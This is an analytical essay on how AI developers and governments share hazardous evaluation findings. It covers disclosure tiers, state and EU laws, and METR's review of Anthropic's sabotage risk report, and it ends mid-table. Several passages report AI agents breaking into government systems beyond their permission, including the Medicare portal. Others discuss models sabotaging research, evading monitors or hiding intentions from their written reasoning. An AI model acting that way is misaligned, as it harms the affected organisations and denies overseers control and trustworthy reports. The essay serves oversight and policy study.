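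The Forum would allow details of a vulnerability to be shared more widely once the developer has repaired it or after a preset time, and it gives 12 months as an example. A fixed period would stop a developer from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by never repairing it, though the brief only permits release and does not require it. Repair is also hard to define. Wording that gets past one company's filter may get past another's, so a fix at one developer can leave others exposed. If the model's weights are available for download, people can keep using the unrepaired version.

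A time limit on withholding makes little sense for biological details. A software flaw usually loses its value once engineers have fixed it, but a correct diagnosis of a failed virus culture will still be correct in 12 months. It may even become more dangerous, since Lewis and colleagues point out that information can grow more hazardous as techniques become cheaper. They recommend judging the future hazard along with the present one. The Forum sets no expiry date for private datasets.

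### More detail for claims of inability

Some of the experts behind the brief think developers should publish more when they claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. They reason that if the evaluator looked for a dangerous ability and found none, the record probably contains less that an attacker could use. They also argue that outsiders need to check the claim, because the developer is using it to argue that the model is safe.

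This rule puts pressure on a company when a weak test would benefit it most. If the developer in the invented test had stopped at 31 percent, it would have had to publish its elicitation in detail. Readers would have seen that it used default settings and no search tool, and many would have suspected that the true figure was higher.

The argument about lower risk applies to only some layers of detail. Instructions that failed to improve a model's score and transcripts full of bad advice are of little use to anyone. But the correct answers, supplied by virologists, are equally hazardous whether the model scores 5 percent or 95 percent, and so is a threat model that lists the steps at which novices fail. A developer claiming that its model lacks a capability can safely publish more about what it did to the model, but not much more about the biology.

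Calling the record harmless is also somewhat circular, because it assumes the model lacks the ability, which is what readers want to find out. If the model does have it, the developer has published a description of a dangerous model and an account of how far its staff got. Even then, outsiders would probably gain more than attackers, because the published methods are by definition ones that did not work. The developer could also give the record to trusted experts first and publish it if they agree.

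Publishing less detail when findings are dangerous also has a drawback, because readers who know about this rule may take a report with little detail as a sign of danger.

### The dispute over elicitation

The handling of elicitation methods shows how the precautionary rule settles disagreements. According to a footnote in the brief, these methods went into the trusted tier because the experts could not agree on making them public. When an item needs high confidence before it can move to a less restricted tier, people who object to publication can block it without winning the argument, as long as the disagreement continues.

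Readers need the details to interpret a score, and other researchers need them to repeat the test. In the invented test, two weeks of work doubled the result, so a reader who doesn't know about that work cannot tell what 62 percent means. But publishing the instructions and tools would save an attacker those two weeks, and news of a large improvement could draw attention to an ability that casual users had missed.

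For the invented test, a general summary that the brief would allow in public might read, "Two people worked for two weeks on instructions and added a literature-search tool." An attacker would learn little from this, since it is already well known that effort improves results. Critics could see that the developer did more than run the test once, but not whether it did the work well.

Dividing the material by the puzzle test is better than putting it all in a single tier. Anyone with access to the model can copy a successful prompt. A general account of fine-tuning a closed model is less useful to outsiders, because fine-tuning usually requires access that only the developer can give. The account becomes more useful if the weights are public. The case for secrecy is strongest for working prompts and software that makes dangerous tasks easier, which is a much smaller category than "model enhancements".

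### Who drew the lines, and who checks them

The tiers came from the Frontier Model Forum's expert discussions, and the Forum describes them as preliminary thinking across its member firms. Those firms run many of the tests and would have to publish the results. Bostrom, who took information hazards seriously, noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on how access to secrets becomes a source of status and power, and added that outsiders often have reason to doubt insiders who insist on secrecy.

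One reply is that the firms know what their records contain, and biosecurity experts also took part. A better one is that the scheme asks for more than its members were publishing. It calls for an example question from every benchmark, with hazardous details removed. OpenAI released its o3 report the following month without one, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found none in the Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports either. This makes it harder to dismiss the tiers as an excuse for secrecy, but it also suggests that a voluntary scheme changes little by itself.

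A second weakness is that the scheme mixes motives. The brief cites misuse, attention hazards and proprietary concerns together as grounds for keeping training data private, and it treats "private or proprietary" datasets as one category. The motive matters because it determines who should be excluded. Protecting a trade secret is a reason to keep a dataset from competitors, but a weak reason to keep it from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A question set about harmless laboratory work could sit in the private tier beside a working attack, and the public could not tell that the questions were withheld only for commercial reasons. Model developers also have access to the tier, and they are the people most able to spoil a test by training on its questions.

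The Forum could reply that good questions are expensive to write, and that companies would write fewer if they had to give them away. It also allows evaluators to share private datasets through trusted networks. These are fair reasons for having a private tier, but they do not explain why developers should be free to withhold an item without stating the reason. Labeling each item "misuse" or "commercial", for example, would take almost no effort.

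The brief also does not name anyone to check the sorting. It advises evaluation teams to weigh the outcome and the severity of the risk when they decide what to disclose, so a team that obtains an embarrassing result can itself decide that the result is too hazardous to publish. The botulinum case suggests that honest people need checking too. The researchers appear to have withheld the sequence in good faith, but the secrecy still delayed the discovery that existing treatment worked. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that a wider pool of readers could suggest better methods for evaluations that developers run in a hurry before release.

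RAND's *Living Framework* sets out a more detailed procedure. Researchers fill in a first form before a project is approved, and a second within eight weeks of its start, or by its midpoint at the latest. At the end they repeat both, and reviewers compare the answers. They score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a five-by-five grid converts the scores into a risk category. Depending on the category, the project goes ahead without restrictions, the researchers leave sensitive methods or data out of their publications, or in rare cases the project stops. An independent review entity is supposed to oversee the process, though in the early stage the organisation's leadership can decide whether to convene it.

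RAND wrote *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* for its own biosecurity research, which includes work on AI in biology. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it acknowledges that its approach relies heavily on self-regulation. Its timing is still an improvement on the Forum's tiers, which sort a record once it exists. A developer that wrote down before a test what it would publish after a low, middling or high score could still protect a dangerous finding, but it would find it harder to claim a hazard as an excuse for withholding a result it disliked.

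The Frontier Model Forum expected its tiers to need regular review as evaluation methods evolved. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (December 2025) still described them as preliminary thinking, and in September 2026 its *Publications* page listed only the March 2025 version. By then the Forum had issued newer briefs on biological thresholds, safeguards against misuse, and AI agents that use biological tools.

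### Trusted networks in practice

The middle tier requires a network to share with. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including repairing safeguards and designing evaluations. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, the pilot covered Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

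The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the implementation details as unclear. The Frontier Model Forum has since disclosed a little more. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It said the exchange had supported safety improvements but did not describe any. The Forum also plans to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish.

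The tiers restrict material such as jailbreaks to people who need it to make a decision. Another developer may well qualify, because its own filter could have the same gap. But the same is true of developers outside the Forum, which in May 2026 was still working to bring in other companies. A network of six firms can keep a secret more easily than a large one, but it can also leave a firm outside the network with a gap in its safeguards that the members have already fixed.

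### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams have a simpler system for sharing sensitive information with one another. Under the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the sender labels a document or message to show how far the recipient may spread it. Version 2.0, from August 2022, is still current, according to the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* page of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The protocol has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The last column shows how the developer in the invented test might use them.

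| Label | Who may see the information | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | The wording that defeats the filter, for the engineers repairing it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The same wording, for another developer's security team |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients who need to know | Advice on blocking the attack, for a supplier of filters and its customers |
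| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but no public channel | Methods in depth, for biosecurity researchers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The main scores |

The Forum's tiers help a developer decide how sensitive a piece of information is, but they don't specify where a trusted network may send it next. The protocol adds a traffic-light label that sets this limit and stays with the document. Recipients who want to share more widely must ask the sender. An AI developer could sort its record by tier and then label each part before sending it.

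"Trusted network" would also need a more precise definition. When a sender uses TLP:GREEN without defining the community, recipients should assume it means people working in cybersecurity and defence. Biology evaluations have no such default, and a virologist, a filter supplier and a rival AI company might disagree about who belongs.

The labels rely on cooperation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes that they are not legally binding, unlike formal classification. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits federal agencies to follow the labels on cybersecurity information that people volunteer, unless doing so conflicts with existing law or policy. FIRST does not intend the labels to affect freedom of information laws. A company therefore could not rely on a red label to keep a finding from someone with a legal right to it.

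FIRST's protocol allows senders to use red and amber labels when wider disclosure would endanger an organisation's privacy, reputation or operations. Protecting reputation makes sense for the victim of a cyberattack, who might otherwise tell nobody. But the same rule would allow a developer to put a red label on a test that its model had failed. Anyone who adapts the protocol for AI evaluations should remove reputation as a reason for restricting disclosure.

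## The case for confidential reports to governments

Supporters of confidential reporting want public authorities to receive findings that are too hazardous to publish, and many of them want the law to require it. A developer that warns its rivals about a working attack can lead them to repair their filters, but only governments can inspect a laboratory or arrest a suspect.

### What a government can do with a finding

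Suppose the developer in the invented test told a health ministry that its unreleased model diagnoses failed virus experiments better than the average virologist. Without announcing why, the ministry could pay for work on a vaccine or ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. A published warning would prompt some of the same precautions, but it would also reach attackers.

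Governments also know things about attackers that developers don't. An intelligence service might know which piece of Lewis and colleagues' puzzle a particular group is missing, for example because the group has a laboratory and live cultures but keeps failing at one step. The developer would have no reason to single out the question about that step from the 400 in its evaluation.

A regulator that receives reports from several companies can compare them. If one company tested its model with default settings and a rival spent two weeks on elicitation, the regulator could ask the first company to test again. The companies could not make this comparison themselves because neither sees the other's report.

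The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes part of this argument in its opening findings. Legislators wrote that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers, and that prompt incident reports let the government respond when dangerous abilities emerge. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted the same basic template.

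### What California publishes

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

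Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages these risks. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must include summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A model report can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

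The public has a right only to summaries. The developer in the hypothetical test could write that it had assessed biological risk, found expert-level skill at diagnosing failed experiments, and repaired a filter before release. It would not have to disclose the 62 percent score, the number of questions or the two weeks of elicitation. A report that followed the STREAM reporting standard would include far more detail.

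A developer may redact these published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must then describe the character of each redaction and its justification, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, the developer could write that, to protect public safety, it had removed a working method of getting past its filter. It may not redact information merely to avoid embarrassment or keep a test usable, and it may redact for privacy only where another law protects that privacy.

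This duty is stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, which do not require a stated reason for each withheld item. But a developer that writes a brief summary may have little to redact. If it leaves out an awkward finding from the start, it has arguably removed nothing and so has nothing to describe. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an omission that reversed a summary's meaning could be illegal. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

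### What California receives in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Internal use matters because companies may give a model access to their code and computers months before they release it. The risks covered include a model getting around the systems that monitor it. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and sends to the office in writing.

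Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It receives the summaries through a confidential portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page also offers this portal to developers and members of the public who want to report a critical safety incident. Developers must report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

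California's public records law normally lets people request documents that an agency holds. SB 53 exempts internal-use assessments, incident reports, and reports from employees who warn of a danger. A journalist therefore cannot use a records request to get a quarterly summary of internal-use assessments, even with the hazardous parts blacked out. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, but the report does not have to include the internal-use summaries.

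Even with these confidentiality protections, the state receives limited information. SB 53 gives it no express right to the unredacted version of a published report, and the confidential material it receives about internal use is a summary. The law explicitly permits Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause does not mention internal-use summaries. Most officials with classified knowledge of attackers are federal, so Cal OES loses much of the benefit of a summary if it cannot clearly share it with them.

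In the invented test, the developer owes the public no transparency report while it delays release to repair its filter. It would have to send Cal OES a summary only if it had assessed a catastrophic risk from internal use, and a virology score mainly concerns what future customers could do with the model. The state might therefore not learn of the model's skill until the day of release, after the months when a confidential warning would have been most useful.

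### How internal-use assessments left the public reports

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual audits by outside assessors and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Legislators also narrowed SB 53 itself, which at one stage required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of internally used models.

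By September 2025 the bill no longer included that requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists its removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Developers would instead send confidential summaries to Cal OES. The analysis also lists dropping independent audits planned for 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some incident categories to events that cause actual harm. Recent amendments had appeared in print only late the week before, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

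The California Legislature gave a different official reason, since the state constitution requires legislators to explain why they are limiting access to public records. It found that information in these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a plausible reason to withhold a description of how a model evaded its monitors, but a weaker reason to withhold a conclusion such as "we found no material risk this quarter". Developers could already redact published documents to protect public safety, so legislators could have kept the assessments public and relied on redaction.

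Companies had a commercial reason to want more confidentiality. A public summary every three months would show competitors what an unreleased model could do and roughly when it gained those abilities. Redaction would not hide all of this, since the timing of an assessment might itself reveal a new model. Protecting this information may justify some loss of openness, but that is a trade-secret argument, and the Legislature defended the exemption on safety grounds.

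### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The grounds for redaction are the same as California's.

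Several small differences strengthen the New York office. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. Officials may pass internal-use summaries, as well as incident reports, to other government bodies, which allows them to reach federal experts, something California left unclear. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Developers also share the cost of running the office.

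Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which gives the signing date as 7 July.

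The Illinois Senate's engrossed version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes how an audit would work. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the strength of its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

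Under that version, a private auditor sees more than the government does. The emergency agency or the Attorney General can ask for the audit report but are entitled only to a redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes have one. The audit covers compliance with the law's transparency duties, including the developer's own framework, so an auditor could find full compliance without deciding whether the model is safe.

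The European Union gives its regulator much fuller access. The AI Act places safety duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Under the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, they also send the office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. These documents must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

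Signatories publish only summarized versions, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and to request only data they strictly need. The developer in the invented test could therefore tell the AI Office how it reached 62 percent and publish only a general description of the result.

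Some companies may remain outside the code, as Meta did when it declined to sign in July 2025, but they must still show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements. The European report is the better document, but it arrives with the model's release. California may get earlier warning because its quarterly summaries can cover models that are still in internal use.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | European Union, AI Act and code |
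|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status at the end of 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
| Confidential recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | AI Office |
| Regular confidential reports | Summaries of internal-use risk | Summaries of internal-use risk | Summaries of internal-use risk | Full framework and model reports |
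| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside reader of redacted text | None named in the redaction rule | None named in the redaction rule | Independent auditor | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

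### Voluntary tests and classified tests

All these laws depend on documents that developers write. Government institutes can instead test the models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, do this under voluntary agreements with companies. An institute's staff see their own test results and whatever else the company chooses to show them. The company learns enough to fix the problems they find.

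The public learns more about some tests than others. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on the biological, cyber and software skills of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on its safeguards. In other cases the developer's model report mentions government testing in a few sentences, so readers know that a test took place but depend on the developer for an account of the result.

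Government testers can find security flaws that a company has missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the systems the agent had access to in that session, and the attack worked about 50 percent of the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day, and the public learned about the attack only after it was no longer a threat. Nobody outside the two organisations could check the account, but a company has little reason to invent serious flaws in its own product.

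When AI models are tested for knowledge of nuclear weapons, the government knows more than the developer, which is the reverse of the usual situation. US law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, so a company cannot simply hire physicists to write questions and answers, as the invented developer hired virologists. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance from its evaluations, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The public learns that the tests happen and that they influence the company's safeguards.

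Companies can still use some of this classified knowledge in public products. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter for nuclear weapons questions that it had built with the agency. Government experts gave the company's engineers a list of warning signs that they were allowed to share, and the engineers used it to design the filter and write artificial test conversations. In a preliminary test the filter caught about 95 percent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Outsiders cannot judge whether the warning signs are the right ones, though they can ask how many conversations the company used and whether real ones would be harder to classify.

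The case for relying on a government is strongest where officials already hold the dangerous knowledge, publication is often a crime, and private experts would struggle to replace those officials. It is weaker in biology, where much of the relevant expertise is in universities and companies. Keeping a biological test inside government would exclude many of the people best able to criticize it.

### The Medicare portal

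An incident in Australia shows what can go wrong when nobody has decided whom to tell or how quickly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards found in public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the Australians that the model had used the server's public interface to run instructions on it without an account or password. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

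OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

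Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented what its agent had done. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the news took nine more to reach the officials who coordinate a national response. The 29-day gap may have been longer, because TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* dates the company's discovery to July in one passage and to mid-August in another.

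During this time, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was not especially sophisticated. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's agents had reached other Australian systems, including a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria. An early warning about one system would have given the operators of the others a reason to check theirs.

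Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The American state laws already allow for partial information, since a developer can file an initial report and amend it later. New York's deadline suits the problem better than California's because it starts with a reasonable belief, which leaves developers less room to wait for certainty.

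Yet the breach would probably not have triggered a report under any of the three state laws. Their definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a government website and copies statistics would not normally meet either condition. The European code comes closer, with a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but someone would still have to decide whether this one was serious.

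Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days. The remedy for the nine days inside government is simpler. Urgent reports should go to a staffed address, and its staff should have a list of officials they must call.

### Whether agencies can check what they receive

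Critics of confidential reporting doubt that officials can verify the reports. In California, a developer runs the test, writes the assessment and summarizes it for the state. Cal OES must review incident reports, but SB 53 does not require it to review internal-use summaries or ask for the evidence behind them. The Attorney General could presumably seek the original documents in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect the summary.

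Employees are the most likely source of that suspicion. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports. But legislators removed contractors from this protection while narrowing the bill, so an outside specialist who graded the transcripts in a biology test might not be covered.

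Regulators can also punish a company for breaking its own framework, but this is difficult when the framework's commitments are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, which limits what a regulator can verify. The study assessed written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score, but enforcement depends on what the company has written.

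A company that adopted the best practices in the group would have scored 54 percent. Regulators could therefore demand much more precision while asking only for what at least one company has already promised. The European approach, in which a framework must meet set criteria, gives officials more to enforce than a law that lets each company choose its own level of detail.

Agencies need technical expertise to interpret even a precise report. An emergency office has experience with fires and earthquakes, but it may have nobody who can tell whether two weeks of elicitation was enough. New York's levy on developers gives its new office money to hire such people. The workload should be manageable, because under a quarterly schedule each large developer submits only four summaries a year. Judging the underlying evaluations would take much more work. An agency could borrow staff from a national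 testing institute or rely on specialists who assess a developer from inside the company.

The Medicare case is somewhat encouraging. Services Australia lost time because nobody noticed the email, but once its cybersecurity staff started work, they confirmed the flaw in about two days with help from their own penetration testers. They had a specific claim to test on their own system. A summary that describes a model's risk as "low" doesn't give officials such a claim to test.

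### Leaks, capture and convenient secrecy

A government archive of dangerous findings would be an attractive target for hackers. If every developer sent its answer keys and working attacks to one office, that office would hold a better collection than any single company does. Exempting a document from records requests doesn't protect it from hackers, even if it keeps journalists from obtaining it, and a public agency can leave a server open to attack for months, as happened with the Medicare portal.

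Officials rarely need copies of that material, however. They could receive the threat model, the scores and the reasoning, and read the most hazardous parts at the developer's premises, as Illinois auditors may have to do. This would slow them down and let the developer control how they see the material. Those drawbacks seem acceptable when the material is a working attack on a model. The arrangement would work poorly for evidence that the developer had misled the agency, because investigators need to be able to take that evidence away.

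Industry capture is harder to prevent. An institute that tests models by invitation needs the company to invite it again, so its staff have a reason to be lenient. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. The industry will fund New York's office, but the law sets the charge, and a developer cannot withhold payment over a finding it dislikes.

Governments may also have their own reasons to keep an alarming result quiet, such as wanting to use a powerful model for defence or to help a domestic company stay ahead of foreign rivals. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. These exclusions leave the public relying on federal agencies to report on themselves, though a state can hardly police the federal government's use of AI.

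Secrecy can suit both sides even when nobody acts in bad faith. The company avoids bad publicity, and the agency avoids questions about what it knew and why it did not act. The messages tabled in Australia show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. A minister released those messages after Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, requested the documents.

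California has a weaker version of that check. Officials may pass incident reports to legislators, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security, and no one can obtain the reports through the public records law. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish the number of internal-use summaries it receives or the names of the companies that sent them, but the agency could still do so. The public could then see whether developers are reporting at all, and the disclosure would reveal almost nothing to an attacker or a competitor.

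## The case for outside reviewers who read the full report

When a developer reports to a government in confidence, the public has to guess what officials made of the report. An outside reviewer can read the same material and publish a verdict. Readers still don't see the confidential material, but they learn whether it would change the conclusion. Investors rely on a similar arrangement when accountants examine a company's books and publish a short signed opinion.

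In the invented biology test, a reviewer could read all 400 questions, the transcripts and the wording that gets past the filter. The reviewer might then report that two weeks of elicitation was a serious attempt to reach the model's limit, and that nothing missing from the model report would change its conclusion. Publishing these findings would not help an attacker, but it would help a customer who could not have judged the virology anyway, as long as the reviewer saw everything relevant and was free to object. The STREAM standard applies the same idea by giving developers credit for details they showed only to an independent party.

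### What METR read in 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (28 October 2025) shows how outside review can work. In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might corrupt safety research or tamper with its successors' training data.

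Anthropic (2025) made all the redacted text available to METR, to an internal group called the Stress-Testing Team, and to technical employees more broadly. It asked METR and the Stress-Testing Team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

A small group at METR received the draft on 20 August, with the proposed redactions and the replacement text. Anthropic also sent a draft of its internal team's review, sample data from earlier behavioral tests of the models, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff and got permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, and published the checklist but not the answers.

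Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the text that people check. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Something similar happened in August 2026, when Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems, and had disclosed three. It then found a set of transcripts that its search had missed, and that set contained a fourth incident, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its assessment of all four. Both times, a company learned something about its own models because it had to prepare an answer for outsiders,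 before those outsiders reached any conclusion.

Even a reviewer with this much access has to take some things on trust. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models. It had also hoped to check the company's answers by privately interviewing employees who had not seen those answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

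### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions by four tests. The last column gives METR's answers.

| Test | Question for the reviewer | METR's answer on the pilot report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information is missing, and how much? | Relatively small cuts, each marked in place, about data filtering, training methods, differences between models and the status of internal research |
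| Justification | Do the company's public reasons hold up? | Yes; the missing text concerned misuse or commercial secrets |
| Balance | Is the company's interest in secrecy strong enough to outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes; publishing the text would have brought little benefit or done harm |
| Materiality | Does the missing text matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Some of it mattered to METR's assessment, but withholding it was appropriate |

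The scope test gives readers an assurance they could not get themselves, because a company can remove text without leaving a black bar. METR had both versions and confirmed that the public one accurately marked the cuts.

The material redactions concerned how Anthropic's models differed from one another. METR wanted to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4. It also needed to know how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, to decide whether the report's conclusion covered both. Part of the evidence was an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing that accounts for improvements in algorithms. Competitors could plausibly benefit from such details, so METR suggested that Anthropic summarize them. Readers of the final report learned that METR had received the estimate, along with some details on how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed.

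As a result, readers know which step in the argument depends on hidden figures and that someone outside the company has seen them. They do not know whether the figures are right, and METR could not verify the estimate either.

The materiality test is too narrow as Anthropic wrote it, because it covers only hidden text that matters to the reviewer's *disagreements*. But METR relied partly on information the public could not see when it agreed that the conclusion covered Opus 4.1. Readers need a warning in such a case because they cannot check the reviewer's reasoning. METR gave one by answering the broader question of which redactions were material to its assessment of the claims. A reviewer who answered only Anthropic's question could have reported that no redaction was material.

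METR agreed that the risk was very low and found the published evidence, taken as a whole, strong enough to support that conclusion. But it thought that Anthropic was probably overconfident about its ability to notice deceptive reasoning, and that the report did not explain how the company had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, after Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but readers learn little about the earlier problems beyond their number.

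### Three agreements, one failed argument

METR has since reviewed two more of Anthropic's documents. It agreed with the conclusion every time, but its opinion of the evidence got worse.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
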